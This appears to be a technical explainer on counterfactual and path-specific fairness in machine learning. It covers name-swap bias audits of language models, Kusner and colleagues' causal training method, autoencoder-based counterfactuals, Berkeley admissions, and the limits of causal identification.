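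The outcome was the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Across five models, adding "Black" raised the average score by 0.102 and adding "White" raised it by 0.025, while adding "standing" lowered it by 0.008. Inserting an extra word therefore doesn't explain the average effect. But that average comes from three of the models, and in the other two, the effects of "Black" and "standing" differed by less than 0.01. A single placebo word is also a weak control. And a change in accuracy on a fairness test doesn't show that a model would treat Black people better or worse.

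### Comparing six groups at once

Noise causes another error when an audit compares more than two groups. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on invented job, loan and medical profiles. Each profile had six versions, identical except for a name that suggested a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The profiles contained no other demographic information. The test produced 7,909 decisions in all.

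In an early draft, Morla and colleagues mistook what was almost entirely a statistical artefact for substantial disparity. They found that the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs on the same profile. Normally distributed noise alone would give a ratio of about 2.25 (2.534/1.128), because the range of six random draws is wider on average than the difference between two. The final version compares the six-group gap with the gap expected among six noisy runs.

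They also tested whether some groups consistently scored higher than others. If names made no difference, shuffling the group labels within each set of six would usually leave the group averages about as far apart as before. After correction for multiple testing, the averages were significantly further apart with the real labels than with shuffled ones in 4 of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. All four involved hiring, and in each the names of White men received the lowest scores, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100.

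That is the opposite of what hiring audits usually test for. The effect is small, and three of the four models came from one company. Morla and colleagues say this is the claim they would most expect a replication to overturn.

### What else a name signals

An effect that clearly exceeds the noise may still not be caused by perceived race or gender, because names also suggest social class and differ in familiarity. When Morla and colleagues gave two language models only the names, the models classified the Hispanic names as foreign-born in 70 and 100 per cent of cases, compared with at most 10 per cent for the White and Black names. A low score for a Hispanic name could therefore reflect perceived immigration status. The White men's names may also be confounded, because human raters found them harder to pronounce than those of all but one other group.

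Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name's quirks, but it doesn't remove an association with class that the whole group's names share. Whether that association is a distortion or part of what race means depends on one's view of race.

Spelling can also affect the result of a name swap. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, studied a search model that scores how well a professional profile answers a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" The main experiment used 55,440 name swaps. In a smaller comparison, swapping one name for another changed the score by 11.4 per cent on average, substituting invented strings of letters changed it by 13.7 per cent, and changing a number changed it by 1.5 per cent.

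Kong also tried to predict how each name would affect part of the score. Short letter sequences in the name explained about 13 per cent of the variation, and race and gender labels explained about 11 per cent. An auditor therefore can't infer bias from a changed score alone, though these results don't rule out social bias, because names associated with the same group often have similar spellings.

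### What stays in the text

Text usually contains traces of group membership other than names and identity words. Young and Matthews cite Ethan Zhang's work on emergency triage, which found that medication names and the wording of a complaint can reveal demographic information even without explicit identifiers.

When an auditor swaps only the name, other traces of gender remain in both versions of the text. A model that penalises those traces will do so equally in both versions and pass the test. The name's effect may also be small because the model has already inferred gender from the rest of the text, so a small effect doesn't show that gender has no influence on the output. Blinding has the same weakness, since, as Garg and colleagues point out, a classifier may still discriminate through words associated with an identity word that has been hidden from it.

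To isolate the effect of the name, Morla and colleagues invent profiles that contain no other demographic traces, but real applicants don't write such profiles. Morla and colleagues cite earlier work in which instructions to avoid bias reduced hiring disparities in stripped-down prompts but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail.

### Whether this is counterfactual fairness

The label fits best when the sensitive attribute is a property of the text. "Some people are gay" mentions a group, and changing the group means changing one word. Even then, changing one word may not be enough, since "Christians go to church" should become "Jews go to temple". Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion implies a simple causal model of how people write text. In that model, the choice of identity word affects no other word.

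The assumption is much less plausible when the attribute belongs to a person. Young and Matthews describe their triage audit as applying Kusner and colleagues' framework, but the audit holds each patient's complaint, vital signs and medications constant, even though sex can affect all of these. Morla and colleagues more carefully call their method a name substitution, distinguish it from the counterfactual that Kusner and colleagues define, and do not claim the stronger guarantee.

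These audits are still worth doing because the auditor decides which name goes on which application, so nothing in an applicant's background can influence both the name and the model's rating. Any difference in ratings is therefore an effect of the edit, apart from noise that repeated runs can measure, and the auditor doesn't need a causal graph to establish this. The auditor can also see both outcomes for the same application, which is impossible for the counterfactuals of real people.

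An auditor again needs causal assumptions to draw a broader conclusion. To attribute the effect to the gender a name suggests, the auditor needs to rule out other explanations by testing paraphrases, placebos and a varied set of names. To claim that the model would have treated a particular woman the same had she been a man, the auditor needs to know how her record would have differed. Even without that knowledge, a hospital should not rely on a model that repeatedly rates the same description of chest pain as less urgent when the patient is a woman, unless there is a medical reason for the difference.

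## Training a predictor from a fully specified causal model

A developer who has a causal graph and its equations can work out how a person's record would have differed if they had belonged to another group. Often the developer doesn't need that other record, because they can build a predictor that uses only information that group membership could not have changed. Kusner and colleagues base their training method on a short lemma to this effect.

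### The non-descendant lemma

The lemma mentioned earlier states that any predictor that is a function only of non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair. The background variables U count as non-descendants because no observed variable causes them. In the proof, the developer infers U from the person's actual record, so the distribution over U is the same whichever group the developer then considers. For a given U, changing A leaves every non-descendant at the same value, because its equation contains neither A nor any descendant of A. A predictor that uses only these values therefore has the same output distribution in the actual and counterfactual worlds.

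The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A predictor can use a descendant of A and still be counterfactually fair if A's overall influence cancels out, as it does in the adjusted score X − 10A, which equals 60 + U. Kusner and colleagues warn that this will not happen in general.

### The training algorithm

The university can't observe U, so it has to infer it. The algorithm starts with a causal model and a set of past records with known outcomes Y.

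1. For each person, draw several values of U from P(U | x, a), the distribution that the model implies for someone with that record and group.
2. Replace the person's entry in the training data with several copies, each containing one of the drawn values.
3. Fit a predictor of Y that uses only U and the observed non-descendants of A.
4. For a new person, infer U in the same way and report the average prediction.

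The method uses the group only to infer U. As Loftus and colleagues explain, it deliberately omits a structural equation for Y. The predictor can't use Y when it assesses a new applicant, and past data are enough to fit the relationship between Y and U.

The last step can violate counterfactual fairness when the record doesn't determine U. Suppose again that the university sees only whether an applicant reached 65, and that applicants later succeed if their U is at least 5. An applicant from group 1 who passed has a one in three chance of having a U of at least 5, so the university predicts a probability of one third. Had the same applicant been in group 0, where only people with a U of at least 5 pass, the prediction would have been 1 with probability one third and 0 with probability two thirds. The average is unchanged, but the distribution is different, so the prediction is not counterfactually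 fair.

The lemma still holds because it concerns a function of the applicant's true U, whereas the university can report only a function of its estimate. Kusner and colleagues discuss uncertain background variables and attribute the remaining dependence on A to comparisons between different people, but this example compares an applicant with the same applicant had they belonged to another group.

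### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to supply the inputs, each with stronger assumptions than the last.

| Level | What the developer assumes | What the predictor uses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which variables are downstream of A | Observed non-descendants | Few or no usable variables |
| 2 | Hidden causes with uncertain effects on the record | Inferred hidden causes | The hidden causes may not be what the developer thinks they are |
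| 3 | Deterministic equations with additive errors | The errors, calculated exactly | The equations must hold for each individual |

The test score equation belongs to level 3. The university can use it to recover U exactly, but must assume that being in group 1 adds ten points to every applicant's score, not just ten points on average.

A second example in the same paper illustrates the danger at level 2. Kusner and colleagues modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014. In their model, race and a hidden factor called "criminality" cause searches, arrests and the use of force, and criminality is independent of race. A predictor based on criminality is then fair by assumption. But a hidden factor fitted to police records may also reflect other influences on officers' behaviour. Kusner and colleagues offer the model only as an illustration and don't claim a solid theoretical basis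 for it.

### Predicting grades at law school

Their main experiment used a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average grade from their earlier grades (GPA), law school entrance exam score (LSAT), and two sensitive attributes, race and sex.

Level 1 was no help, because Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex affected all the other variables. For level 2, they postulated a hidden variable, the student's knowledge K, that affects GPA, LSAT and first-year grades. Race and sex also affect all three, but not K. The equation for GPA, for example, is

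GPA = b + w₁K + w₂R + w₃S + noise,

where R is race and S is sex. They inferred K for each student and used it to predict grades. For level 3, they fitted GPA and LSAT separately to race and sex, then used what was left over, the residuals, as inputs. They trained each predictor on 80 per cent of the students and tested it on the rest.

| Predictor | Inputs | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
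| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (level 3) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K (level 2) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair predictors' errors are only 5 to 6 per cent larger than the full predictor's, but this understates the loss of accuracy, because even the full predictor is not very accurate. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness through Auxiliary Variables*, ran a similar comparison on 20,412 students, with race as the only sensitive attribute. Predicting the same grade for everyone gave an error of 0.940. If that figure roughly holds for the original data, Fair Add keeps about a third of the full predictor's advantage over a constant prediction, and Fair K about a sixth. The loss was smaller in their comparison, with errors of 0.883 for the full predictor and 0.904 for Fair K.

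To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the knowledge model was true. They fitted it to the data and used it to simulate students first with their recorded race and sex, then with a different race or sex. The full predictor's grades shifted when race changed but hardly at all when sex changed, because sex had only a weak effect on GPA and LSAT in the fitted model. The unaware predictor showed a similar pattern with smaller shifts.

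This test shows how ordinary predictors would behave in a world where the knowledge model is true. It could not have revealed that the knowledge model was wrong. Kusner and colleagues reply that researchers normally test causal methods on simulations that satisfy the methods' assumptions, to see how well the methods perform with limited data. That is a reasonable way to study an algorithm, but it doesn't show how a real student's grades would have differed.

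### Learning the equations from data

Real relationships may be more complex than the law school equations. Later systems keep the causal graph but replace the hand-written equations with trained neural networks. *Adversarial Learning for Counterfactual Fairness* (Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki, 2020) uses a graph in which A and U both affect the record X and the outcome Y, with no arrow between A and U.

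They start from the variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network infers U from a person's record and a decoder network reconstructs the record from U and A. To produce a counterfactual, the developer infers U, changes A and runs the decoder. The developer then trains a predictor with a penalty for giving different outputs to the actual and counterfactual records.

This procedure can fail even when the autoencoder reconstructs every record perfectly. Suppose the encoder sets U to X − 60 and the decoder returns 60 + U, ignoring A. The autoencoder will reproduce every test score, but when the university changes the group of the applicant who scored 65, the decoder will still return 65. Information about the group has leaked into U, and the supposed counterfactual is the original record with only the group changed.

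Grari and colleagues measured this leakage with a coefficient that runs from 0 (independence) to 1 (complete dependence). On census income data, the coefficient between gender and the inferred U was 0.61 for an ordinary autoencoder whose encoder did not receive gender as an input. Adding a common penalty that pushes the distribution of U in each group towards a fixed shape left it at 0.61. They then used an adversary, a second network trained to predict A from U, and rewarded the encoder for making its predictions less accurate. This reduced the coefficient to 0.18 but made the reconstructed records less accurate.

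U has to be independent of A across the population, but not among people with the same record. In the running example, applicants who scored 65 should have different values of U depending on their group. Kusner and colleagues criticise an earlier method, the variational fair autoencoder, for pushing these values together, which they argue is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

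Real data contain no true counterfactuals to check the results against, so Grari and colleagues also simulated 5,000 car insurance customers, with age as the sensitive attribute and hidden traits such as aggressiveness. Because they wrote the equations that generated the data, they could calculate each customer's true counterfactual. The unfairness scores below are the average squared difference between actual and counterfactual predictions, on a log-odds scale.

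| Method used to generate counterfactuals for training | Accuracy | Unfairness on adversarial counterfactuals | Unfairness on true counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 95.89% | 0.0757 | 0.1327 |
| Autoencoder with the common penalty | 99.29% | 0.0893 | 0.1557 |
| Autoencoder with an adversary | 93.19% | 0.0001 | 0.0014 |

Without any fairness penalty, accuracy was 99.49 per cent and true unfairness was about 0.18. The adversarial method therefore removed nearly all the unfairness but lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. However, every predictor looked fairer than it was when measured with generated counterfactuals. On the real datasets, Grari and colleagues had to score all the methods with counterfactuals from their own system, which favours the predictor trained on them.

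Other autoencoders organise the hidden factors differently. *Counterfactual Fairness with Disentangled Causal Effect Variational Autoencoder* separates them into two sets. *Disentangled Representation with Causal Constraints for Counterfactual Fairness* (2022) arranges the learned features according to a causal graph over concepts, and its fairness result depends on that graph.

### When the inferred background is wrong

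Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, object that the data do not identify the hidden variables in these autoencoders, so a network can fit the records well and still generate the wrong counterfactuals. They instead generate the counterfactual record directly, without inferring U. One network estimates what a person's record would have been in the other group, and a second predicts which of the two records is real.

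Ma and colleagues prove that this can narrow the counterfactual to two candidates for a single continuous variable that always rises or always falls with its background noise. They assume that no hidden factor affects both the group and that variable once the model accounts for the observed non-descendants. One candidate keeps a person's rank within the group, and the other reverses it. For the applicant who scored 65, five points above the average for group 0, the candidates are 75 if the rank is kept and 65 if it is reversed.

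To guard against choosing the wrong generator, Ma and colleagues train ten and penalise the predictor for the largest unfairness measured with any of them. The theorem requires the worst case over every generator that fits the data equally well, but ten training runs might all converge to the same one. They checked fairness against known counterfactuals in simulated law school data. They reported gains of up to about 30 per cent over earlier methods on a combined score for accuracy and fairness.

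Another approach keeps the inference of U but corrects its errors. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) uses a neural network for each structural equation in a given graph and another to infer U. If the network that infers U makes errors, the system can violate the rules that counterfactuals must satisfy, even if the other networks are accurate.

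One such rule is that if the university computes every applicant's score under membership of group 1, the resulting distribution should match the scores that group 1 actually obtained, with an average of 70. Kher and colleagues add a penalty for departures from this rule. Errors in individual counterfactuals can still cancel out, because the rule applies only to the population as a whole. If several models satisfy the rule, Kher and colleagues can add a preference for counterfactuals close to the actual records. This preference determines which model is chosen, but it is not evidence that a change of group would have made little difference to a person's life.

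Kher and colleagues also replace the usual fairness penalty, which compares predictions through squared differences or averages, with one that compares their whole distributions. The one-third example above shows why this matters. Their reported comparison uses the new generator throughout and changes only the penalty, so it supports the new penalty but doesn't show that their counterfactuals are more accurate than those of Grari and colleagues.

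Some developers avoid uncertainty about U by design. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026), which generates versions of chest X-rays with a different race, sex or age, makes every learned equation invertible so that the system can recover the noise exactly. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) instead recovers a hidden trait and draws the remaining noise afresh. For example, a student would keep the same ability in the counterfactual world but may no longer have a distracting neighbour during homework. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to demographic parity among people with the same hidden trait. The developer still needs a rule for recovering the trait and has to decide which of a person's circumstances count as luck.

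### The accuracy cost of fairness

Even with perfect counterfactuals, fairness can reduce accuracy. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calculates the smallest possible loss, assuming that A is independent of U and that, within each group, X and U determine each other. The test score equation satisfies both assumptions.

Let f(x, a) be the most accurate predictor with no fairness constraint, and let x′ be the record that the person would have had in the other group, a′. The most accurate counterfactually fair predictor is

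P(A = a) f(x, a) + P(A = a′) f(x′, a′).

The formula averages the predictions for the actual and counterfactual records, weighted by the size of each group, because a fair predictor must give the same prediction to everyone with the same U, whatever their group. Under squared error, the best such prediction is the average outcome for people with that U, which the formula calculates. A predictor fitted on U alone, as in the original algorithm, estimates the same average, but a developer can apply the formula to an existing predictor without retraining it.

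Take the earlier case of discrimination after graduation, Y = U + 5A, where the unconstrained predictor gives the applicant who scored 65 a prediction of 5 in the actual world and 10 in group 1. If the groups are of equal size, the fair prediction is 7.5 in both worlds. The increase in mean squared error is

Var(A) × E[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²],

which here is 0.25 × 25 = 6.25. For yes-or-no outcomes, under the standard cross-entropy measure of error, the cost is the information that A provides about Y once U is known. In both cases, the cost is zero if A adds nothing to the prediction of Y once U is known, as in the red car example.

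The weights can distribute this added error unevenly between the groups. If group 1 makes up only a tenth of applicants, the fair prediction is 5.5 and the increase in mean squared error falls to 2.25. But predictions for group 1 are then 4.5 points too low, while those for group 0 are only half a point too high. This error is also measured against recorded outcomes, which in this example include the effects of discrimination, so a university that regards those five points as unjust may not want to predict them.

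The averaging formula makes any predictor fair, even an inaccurate one, if the counterfactual records are correct. If those records are wrong by at most ε, and the prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the record, then a person's actual and counterfactual predictions differ by at most Lε. A developer who could bound the error would therefore have an approximate guarantee of fairness, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that true counterfactuals are hard to obtain in most applications.

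They also suggest training on counterfactual copies that keep the original outcome. This resembles the earlier training on flipped records, except that the copies differ in their features as well as their group. If the counterfactuals are correct, the optimal predictor is the same as with averaging. In a test on simulated law school data with estimated counterfactuals, this version was fairer and more accurate than two earlier methods that relied on an estimate of U.

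### Fair according to which model?

The lemma guarantees that a function of the true U and the non-descendants is counterfactually fair in the developer's model. The proof relies only on the model's graph and equations, so it doesn't show that they describe the world accurately. If the equations are wrong, the value that the developer calls U may depend on the group, and a predictor based on it can be unfair to real people.

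Loftus and colleagues see an advantage in writing the equations down, because critics can then examine the assumptions. Data can also contradict some of these assumptions. Under X = 60 + 10A + U, for instance, the recovered values of U should have the same distribution in both groups. If they are more spread out in group 1, the model is wrong. If the distributions match, the data are consistent with the model in this respect, but the university still hasn't observed what the applicant who scored 65 would have scored in the other group.

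## Permitting some causal routes and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness forbids a prediction from depending on the sensitive attribute through any causal route, which can be stricter than people want. The usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where sex might affect the decision directly or through the applicant's choice of department.

In the autumn of 1973, the University of California, Berkeley decided on 12,763 applicants, admitting about 44.2 per cent of the men and 34.6 per cent of the women (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, 2025). The statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues compared men's and women's admission rates within each department and found no significant differences. Women had applied more often to departments that were hard to get into.

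Even if no department considered sex, a rejected woman might have applied to a less competitive department and been admitted had she been a man, so the decisions would fail counterfactual fairness. Bhadane and colleagues prove that in this setting the criterion implies demographic parity, so the gap in admission rates is enough to show that the decisions violate counterfactual fairness. Anyone who thinks departments should not be held responsible for who applies to them needs a narrower criterion that forbids the direct route from sex to admission and permits the route through department choice.

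### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

The overall gap in admission rates doesn't show which route produced it. Plečko and Bareinboim give two invented models of Berkeley, each with a gap of 14 percentage points between men and women. In one, science departments admit 80 per cent of applicants and arts departments 10 per cent, whatever their sex, but 70 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women apply to science. In the other, department makes no difference, and the university admits 24 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women.

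To separate the routes, let M be a mediator, a variable that A affects and that in turn affects the outcome Y. Write Y(a, M(a′)) for the outcome a person would have if their group were a but their mediator took the value it would have had in group a′. Then

direct effect = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))],

indirect effect = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))].

The two add up to the total effect of the group. The rest of the observed gap is the spurious effect, which comes from factors that are associated with the group but not caused by it.

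The test score can illustrate all three. Suppose M is the number of advanced courses an applicant took, counted from the average for group 0, and

M = 2A + V and X = 60 + 4A + 3M + W,

where V and W are independent background noise, symmetric around zero. Substituting the first equation into the second gives X = 60 + 10A + U, with U = 3V + W, so this is the old model in more detail. The direct effect is 4 points, perhaps because the questions assume knowledge that is more common in group 1. The indirect effect, through courses, is 6.

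To add a spurious effect, suppose that 60 per cent of group 1 and 20 per cent of group 0 were born in cities, and that city-born applicants score five points more in either group. The observed gap would rise by 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, to 12, but moving an applicant from group 0 to group 1 would still add only ten points to their score.

### Path-specific fairness

Path-specific fairness forbids the influence of A along some causal routes and permits it along others. Let Π be the set of forbidden routes, and let Ŷ(Π, a′) be the prediction if A took the value a′ along those routes and kept its actual value along all others. One version of the criterion requires

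P(Ŷ(Π, a′) = y | X = x, M = m, A = a) = P(Ŷ = y | X = x, M = m, A = a)

for every record, alternative group and possible prediction. As *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out, path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness when Π contains every route from A to the decision.

Suppose the university accepts the effect of courses and forbids all other influence of the group. The applicant in group 0 who scored 65 took one more course than the group's average, so V = 1 and W = 2.

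| Routes on which A changes to 1 | M | X | X − 4A | X − 10A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual record) | 1 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Forbidden routes only | 1 | 69 | 65 | 59 |
| Route through courses only | 3 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| All routes | 3 | 75 | 71 | 65 |

Path-specific fairness requires the first two rows to match, while counterfactual fairness requires the first and last to match. The score X − 4A meets the path-specific requirement but not the counterfactual one. The fully adjusted score, X − 10A, meets the counterfactual requirement but not the path-specific one, because it also removes the six points that the university has decided to allow.

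The university needs to know each applicant's group to make the right deduction. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) shows that a linear predictor without access to A generally cannot remove forbidden influence without also losing permitted influence. Here, such a predictor would have to ignore the test score and rely on courses alone.

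### Two causal stories behind the same data

A breakdown by department would distinguish Plečko and Bareinboim's two models, because only one has equal admission rates within departments. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even a complete breakdown of the data can be insufficient to distinguish two models.

They call a variable resolving if A affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination if some causal path from A reaches it without passing through a resolving variable. They prove that no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the group, features, outcome and prediction can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination.

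The proof uses two sets of equations, each of which can be read as describing a school. Half the pupils belong to group −1 and half to group 1. X₁ is the level of a pupil's mathematics course, X₂ is a test result, and Y is 1 if the pupil has mastered the subject and −1 otherwise. The school treats course level as a resolving variable.

- In the first story, group affects course level, and course level alone determines the chance of mastery. The test result is the course level minus A, because the test is harder on group 1.
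- In the second story, group affects mastery directly, perhaps because teachers neglect group −1. Mastery affects the test result, and the school then sets the course level by adding A to that result. Course level has no effect on mastery.

In the second story, the log-odds of mastery are 2A before the test. The test result X₂ is normally distributed around Y with a variance of 1, so seeing it adds 2X₂ to the log-odds. The total is 2A + 2X₂, which equals 2X₁ because X₁ = A + X₂. In the first story, the log-odds are 2X₁ from the start, and X₁ has the same distribution within each group as in the second. Since X₂ = X₁ − A in both, the two stories have the same joint distribution.

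The best predictor is X₁ in both cases. In the first, the group influences X₁ only through course level, which is permitted. In the second, the best prediction is a function of A and X₂, so the group's influence bypasses course level.

That last step depends on how one draws the predictor. A program that used the course level instead of A and X₂ would give the same numbers, but all of the group's influence would pass through the resolving variable. The match also requires exact coefficients. If group contributed 3A to the log-odds in the second story, A would help predict mastery even among pupils at the same course level, which cannot happen in the first story.

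Researchers who learn graphs from data often assume that such coincidences don't occur, an assumption called faithfulness. With it, they can exclude some graphs, though the direction of some arrows may remain unknown. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. Their theorem therefore rules out a general test based on data alone, but not tests that combine data with causal assumptions weaker than a full graph.

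### Limiting the forbidden effect during training

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) treat discrimination as an effect along forbidden causal routes and limit the size of that effect while fitting a model.

1. Choose the forbidden routes and express their effect in terms of the observed data. With a mediator M and other background factors C, and no hidden common causes, the direct effect is Σ (E[Y | A = 1, m, c] − E[Y | A = 0, m, c]) P(m | A = 0, c) P(c), summed over m and c.
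2. Find the model that fits the data best while keeping the estimated effect between two chosen limits.
3. For a new person, predict from the constrained model, averaging over the features whose distributions the constraint may have altered.

The third step is needed because the constrained model describes a hypothetical fair world, but new applicants come from the real one. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) identifies this mismatch as a key difficulty of the approach.

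Nabi and Shpitser predicted reoffending from Florida court records. They permitted race to influence the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. Without this constraint, the direct effect of being African-American rather than white multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. Keeping this ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 per cent. Deleting race from the model instead reduced accuracy to 64.0 per cent.

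Accuracy fell much more on census income data, from 82 to 72 per cent, when they forbade both the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status. The corresponding ratio was 3.16 before the constraint. The constrained model's accuracy is no better than the roughly 74 per cent that Chiappa and Gillam report for a dummy classifier in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018).

### Correcting only the affected variables

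Chiappa and Gillam attribute the loss to the averaging step, which discards individual information about every variable downstream of A on a forbidden route. In the running example, the university would have to ignore each applicant's actual test score.

Their alternative is to correct the score. Take an applicant from group 1 with M = 3 and X = 75.

1. Infer the noise from the record: W = 75 − 60 − 4 − 9 = 2.
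2. Set A to its baseline value, 0, on the forbidden arrow from A to X, and leave the arrow from A to M alone.
3. Recompute the score: 60 + 0 + 9 + 2 = 71.

The result keeps the six points from courses and the applicant's own noise. Any variable that depends on X would also need recomputing from the corrected score, even if the arrow from A to that variable were permitted. Loftus and colleagues propose a related method that infers hidden variables from features already judged fair along the relevant paths and trains a predictor on them.

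For complex data, Chiappa and Gillam replace the linear equations with neural networks and infer a hidden variable for each feature that needs correcting. During training, they penalize differences between the groups' distributions of these variables, to limit the kind of leakage that Grari and colleagues later measured.

They tested the method on Berkeley records that they had altered to add direct discrimination against women. A predictor using department alone was 67.9 per cent accurate, and one that also used sex was 71.6 per cent accurate. The corrected predictor was 67.1 per cent accurate, close to the target of 67.9. This shows that the correction lost little useful information, but accuracy is only indirect evidence that it removed the forbidden influence.

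The trade-off is clearer in the census data. After 8,000 training steps, the penalty had removed most of the leakage through marital status, and the corrected predictor was 80.2 per cent accurate, well above Nabi and Shpitser's 72 per cent. By 20,000 steps, its accuracy had fallen to that of the dummy classifier. A developer must therefore decide when to stop training, without true counterfactuals to check the result against.

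### Sorting variables instead of drawing every arrow

Drawing a full graph of the census data requires a decision about every pair of variables. Plečko and Bareinboim propose a coarser graph, the standard fairness model, with four parts: the sensitive attribute, the outcome, the confounders and the mediators. The attribute may be associated with the confounders but does not affect them, whereas it may affect the mediators.

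In the model of the Florida court records, age and sex are confounders of the effect of race, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are mediators. The analyst doesn't need to know whether juvenile offences affect prior offences, or the form of any of the equations. But the analyst must still assume that no hidden factor affects more than one of the model's four parts (the sensitive attribute, the confounders, the mediators and the outcome), except that hidden factors may link the sensitive attribute with the confounders.

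Under that assumption, the data identify the average direct, indirect and spurious effects. The assumption requires considerably less causal knowledge than Chiappa and Gillam need to correct an individual's record, but it is enough only when all mediators should be treated the same way. Forbidding the route through marital status while permitting one through education requires knowing how the two are related.

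Averages can also hide discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a company that favours men by 20 percentage points among younger applicants and women by the same amount among older ones. If the two age groups are the same size, the average direct effect is zero. Calculating effects for narrower groups can reveal the discrimination.

Mahajan's *CausalFairnessInAction* (2025), a Python package from Amazon, uses the coarse graph. The user supplies lists of sensitive attributes, mediators and, optionally, confounders. The package requires a full graph only for its test of individual counterfactual fairness.

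| Prediction | Gap between groups | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 20.3 points | 16.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Reoffending, Black and white defendants | 32.6 points | 15.4 | 7.1 | 10.1 |

Mahajan interprets the direct part of the income gap as the effect of simply having the social identity of a woman. That reading is too strong unless education and occupation are the only mediators, because the direct part also includes any influence of gender through variables left out of the calculation.

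### Testing Berkeley again

Bickel and his colleagues' conclusion also depended on a causal assumption. The statistician William Kruskal objected that some hidden factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Men and women who applied to the same department could then differ in that factor, so comparing their admission rates would not isolate the effect of sex.

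Bhadane and colleagues tested the data while allowing for such a factor. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then for every department d

max P(D = d, Y = 1 | A = a) + max P(D = d, Y = 0 | A = a) ≤ 1,

where D is the department, Y = 1 means admission, and each maximum is over the two sexes. A violation would reveal a direct effect, given their other assumptions. They drew a million samples from the distribution of admission patterns consistent with the records of the six largest departments, and none violated the inequality. They conclude that the data cannot settle whether the decisions were fair.

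The test could hardly have had a different result. None of the six departments attracted more than a third of the male or female applicants, so the two terms could not add up to more than two thirds. Even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women, the inequality would have held. A contrived hidden factor could explain that pattern too, if it meant that each person would apply as a man to a department that would admit them, and as a woman to a different one that would reject them. To rule out such explanations, we need to know how people chose departments, which the admissions table does not show.

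### Who decides which routes are permitted

The case for a causal graph is stronger with path-specific fairness than with ordinary counterfactual fairness, because a developer cannot state the path-specific requirement without saying which variables lie on which routes. A coarse graph is enough if the only aim is to limit the average direct effect. Treating some mediators differently from others requires a more detailed graph, and correcting individual records also requires structural equations.

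A graph cannot determine which routes are acceptable. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a strength test, which may be a legitimate reason for hiring more men in construction but not in accounting. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, likewise leaves the choice to ethical standards and context.

US law constrains which routes can be permitted in some settings. Plečko and Bareinboim connect the direct route with disparate treatment, which concerns the use of a protected attribute in a decision, and the other routes with disparate impact, which concerns neutral rules that disadvantage a group. An employer may be able to defend such a rule as a business necessity. Plečko and Bareinboim argue that building the causal model requires domain experts, social scientists and policymakers. Cohausz, Kappenberger and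 Stuckenschmidt (2025), in *Causal Graphs and Fairness in Machine Learning*, also call for including stakeholders, and warn that constructing causal graphs is error-prone.

Kilbertus and colleagues distinguish a sceptical view, which forbids every route unless a resolving variable justifies it, from a benevolent one, which permits every route unless it passes through a suspect proxy such as a name. The choice between them determines whether a route through an unexamined variable is forbidden or permitted.

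The organisation that runs a system has an interest in permitting many routes. If the university permitted all influence through courses and test scores, the only forbidden route would be the predictor's direct use of the group. The raw score would then pass, and path-specific fairness would require only a flip test. If the university instead decided that schools had allocated places on advanced courses unfairly, it would also have to remove the six points it had allowed.

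## Why a correct graph can leave the counterfactual open

The university's equation, X = 60 + 10A + U, implies that the applicant from group 0 who scored 65 would have scored 75 in group 1. A different equation fits the same graph and the same records. Keep X = 60 + U for group 0, but for group 1 let

X = 70 − U.

Because U is symmetric around zero, −U has the same distribution as U, so scores in group 1 still average 70 and have the same spread. Even if the university could assign people to groups by coin toss, the two equations would predict the same results. But the applicant, who has U = 5, would now have scored 70 − 5 = 65 in group 1.

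| | Original equation | Reflected equation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in group 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Average score in group 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Applicant's score in group 1 | 75 | 65 |
| Applicant's adjusted score, X − 10A, in group 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Applicant's adjusted score, X − 10A, in group 1 | 65 | 55 |

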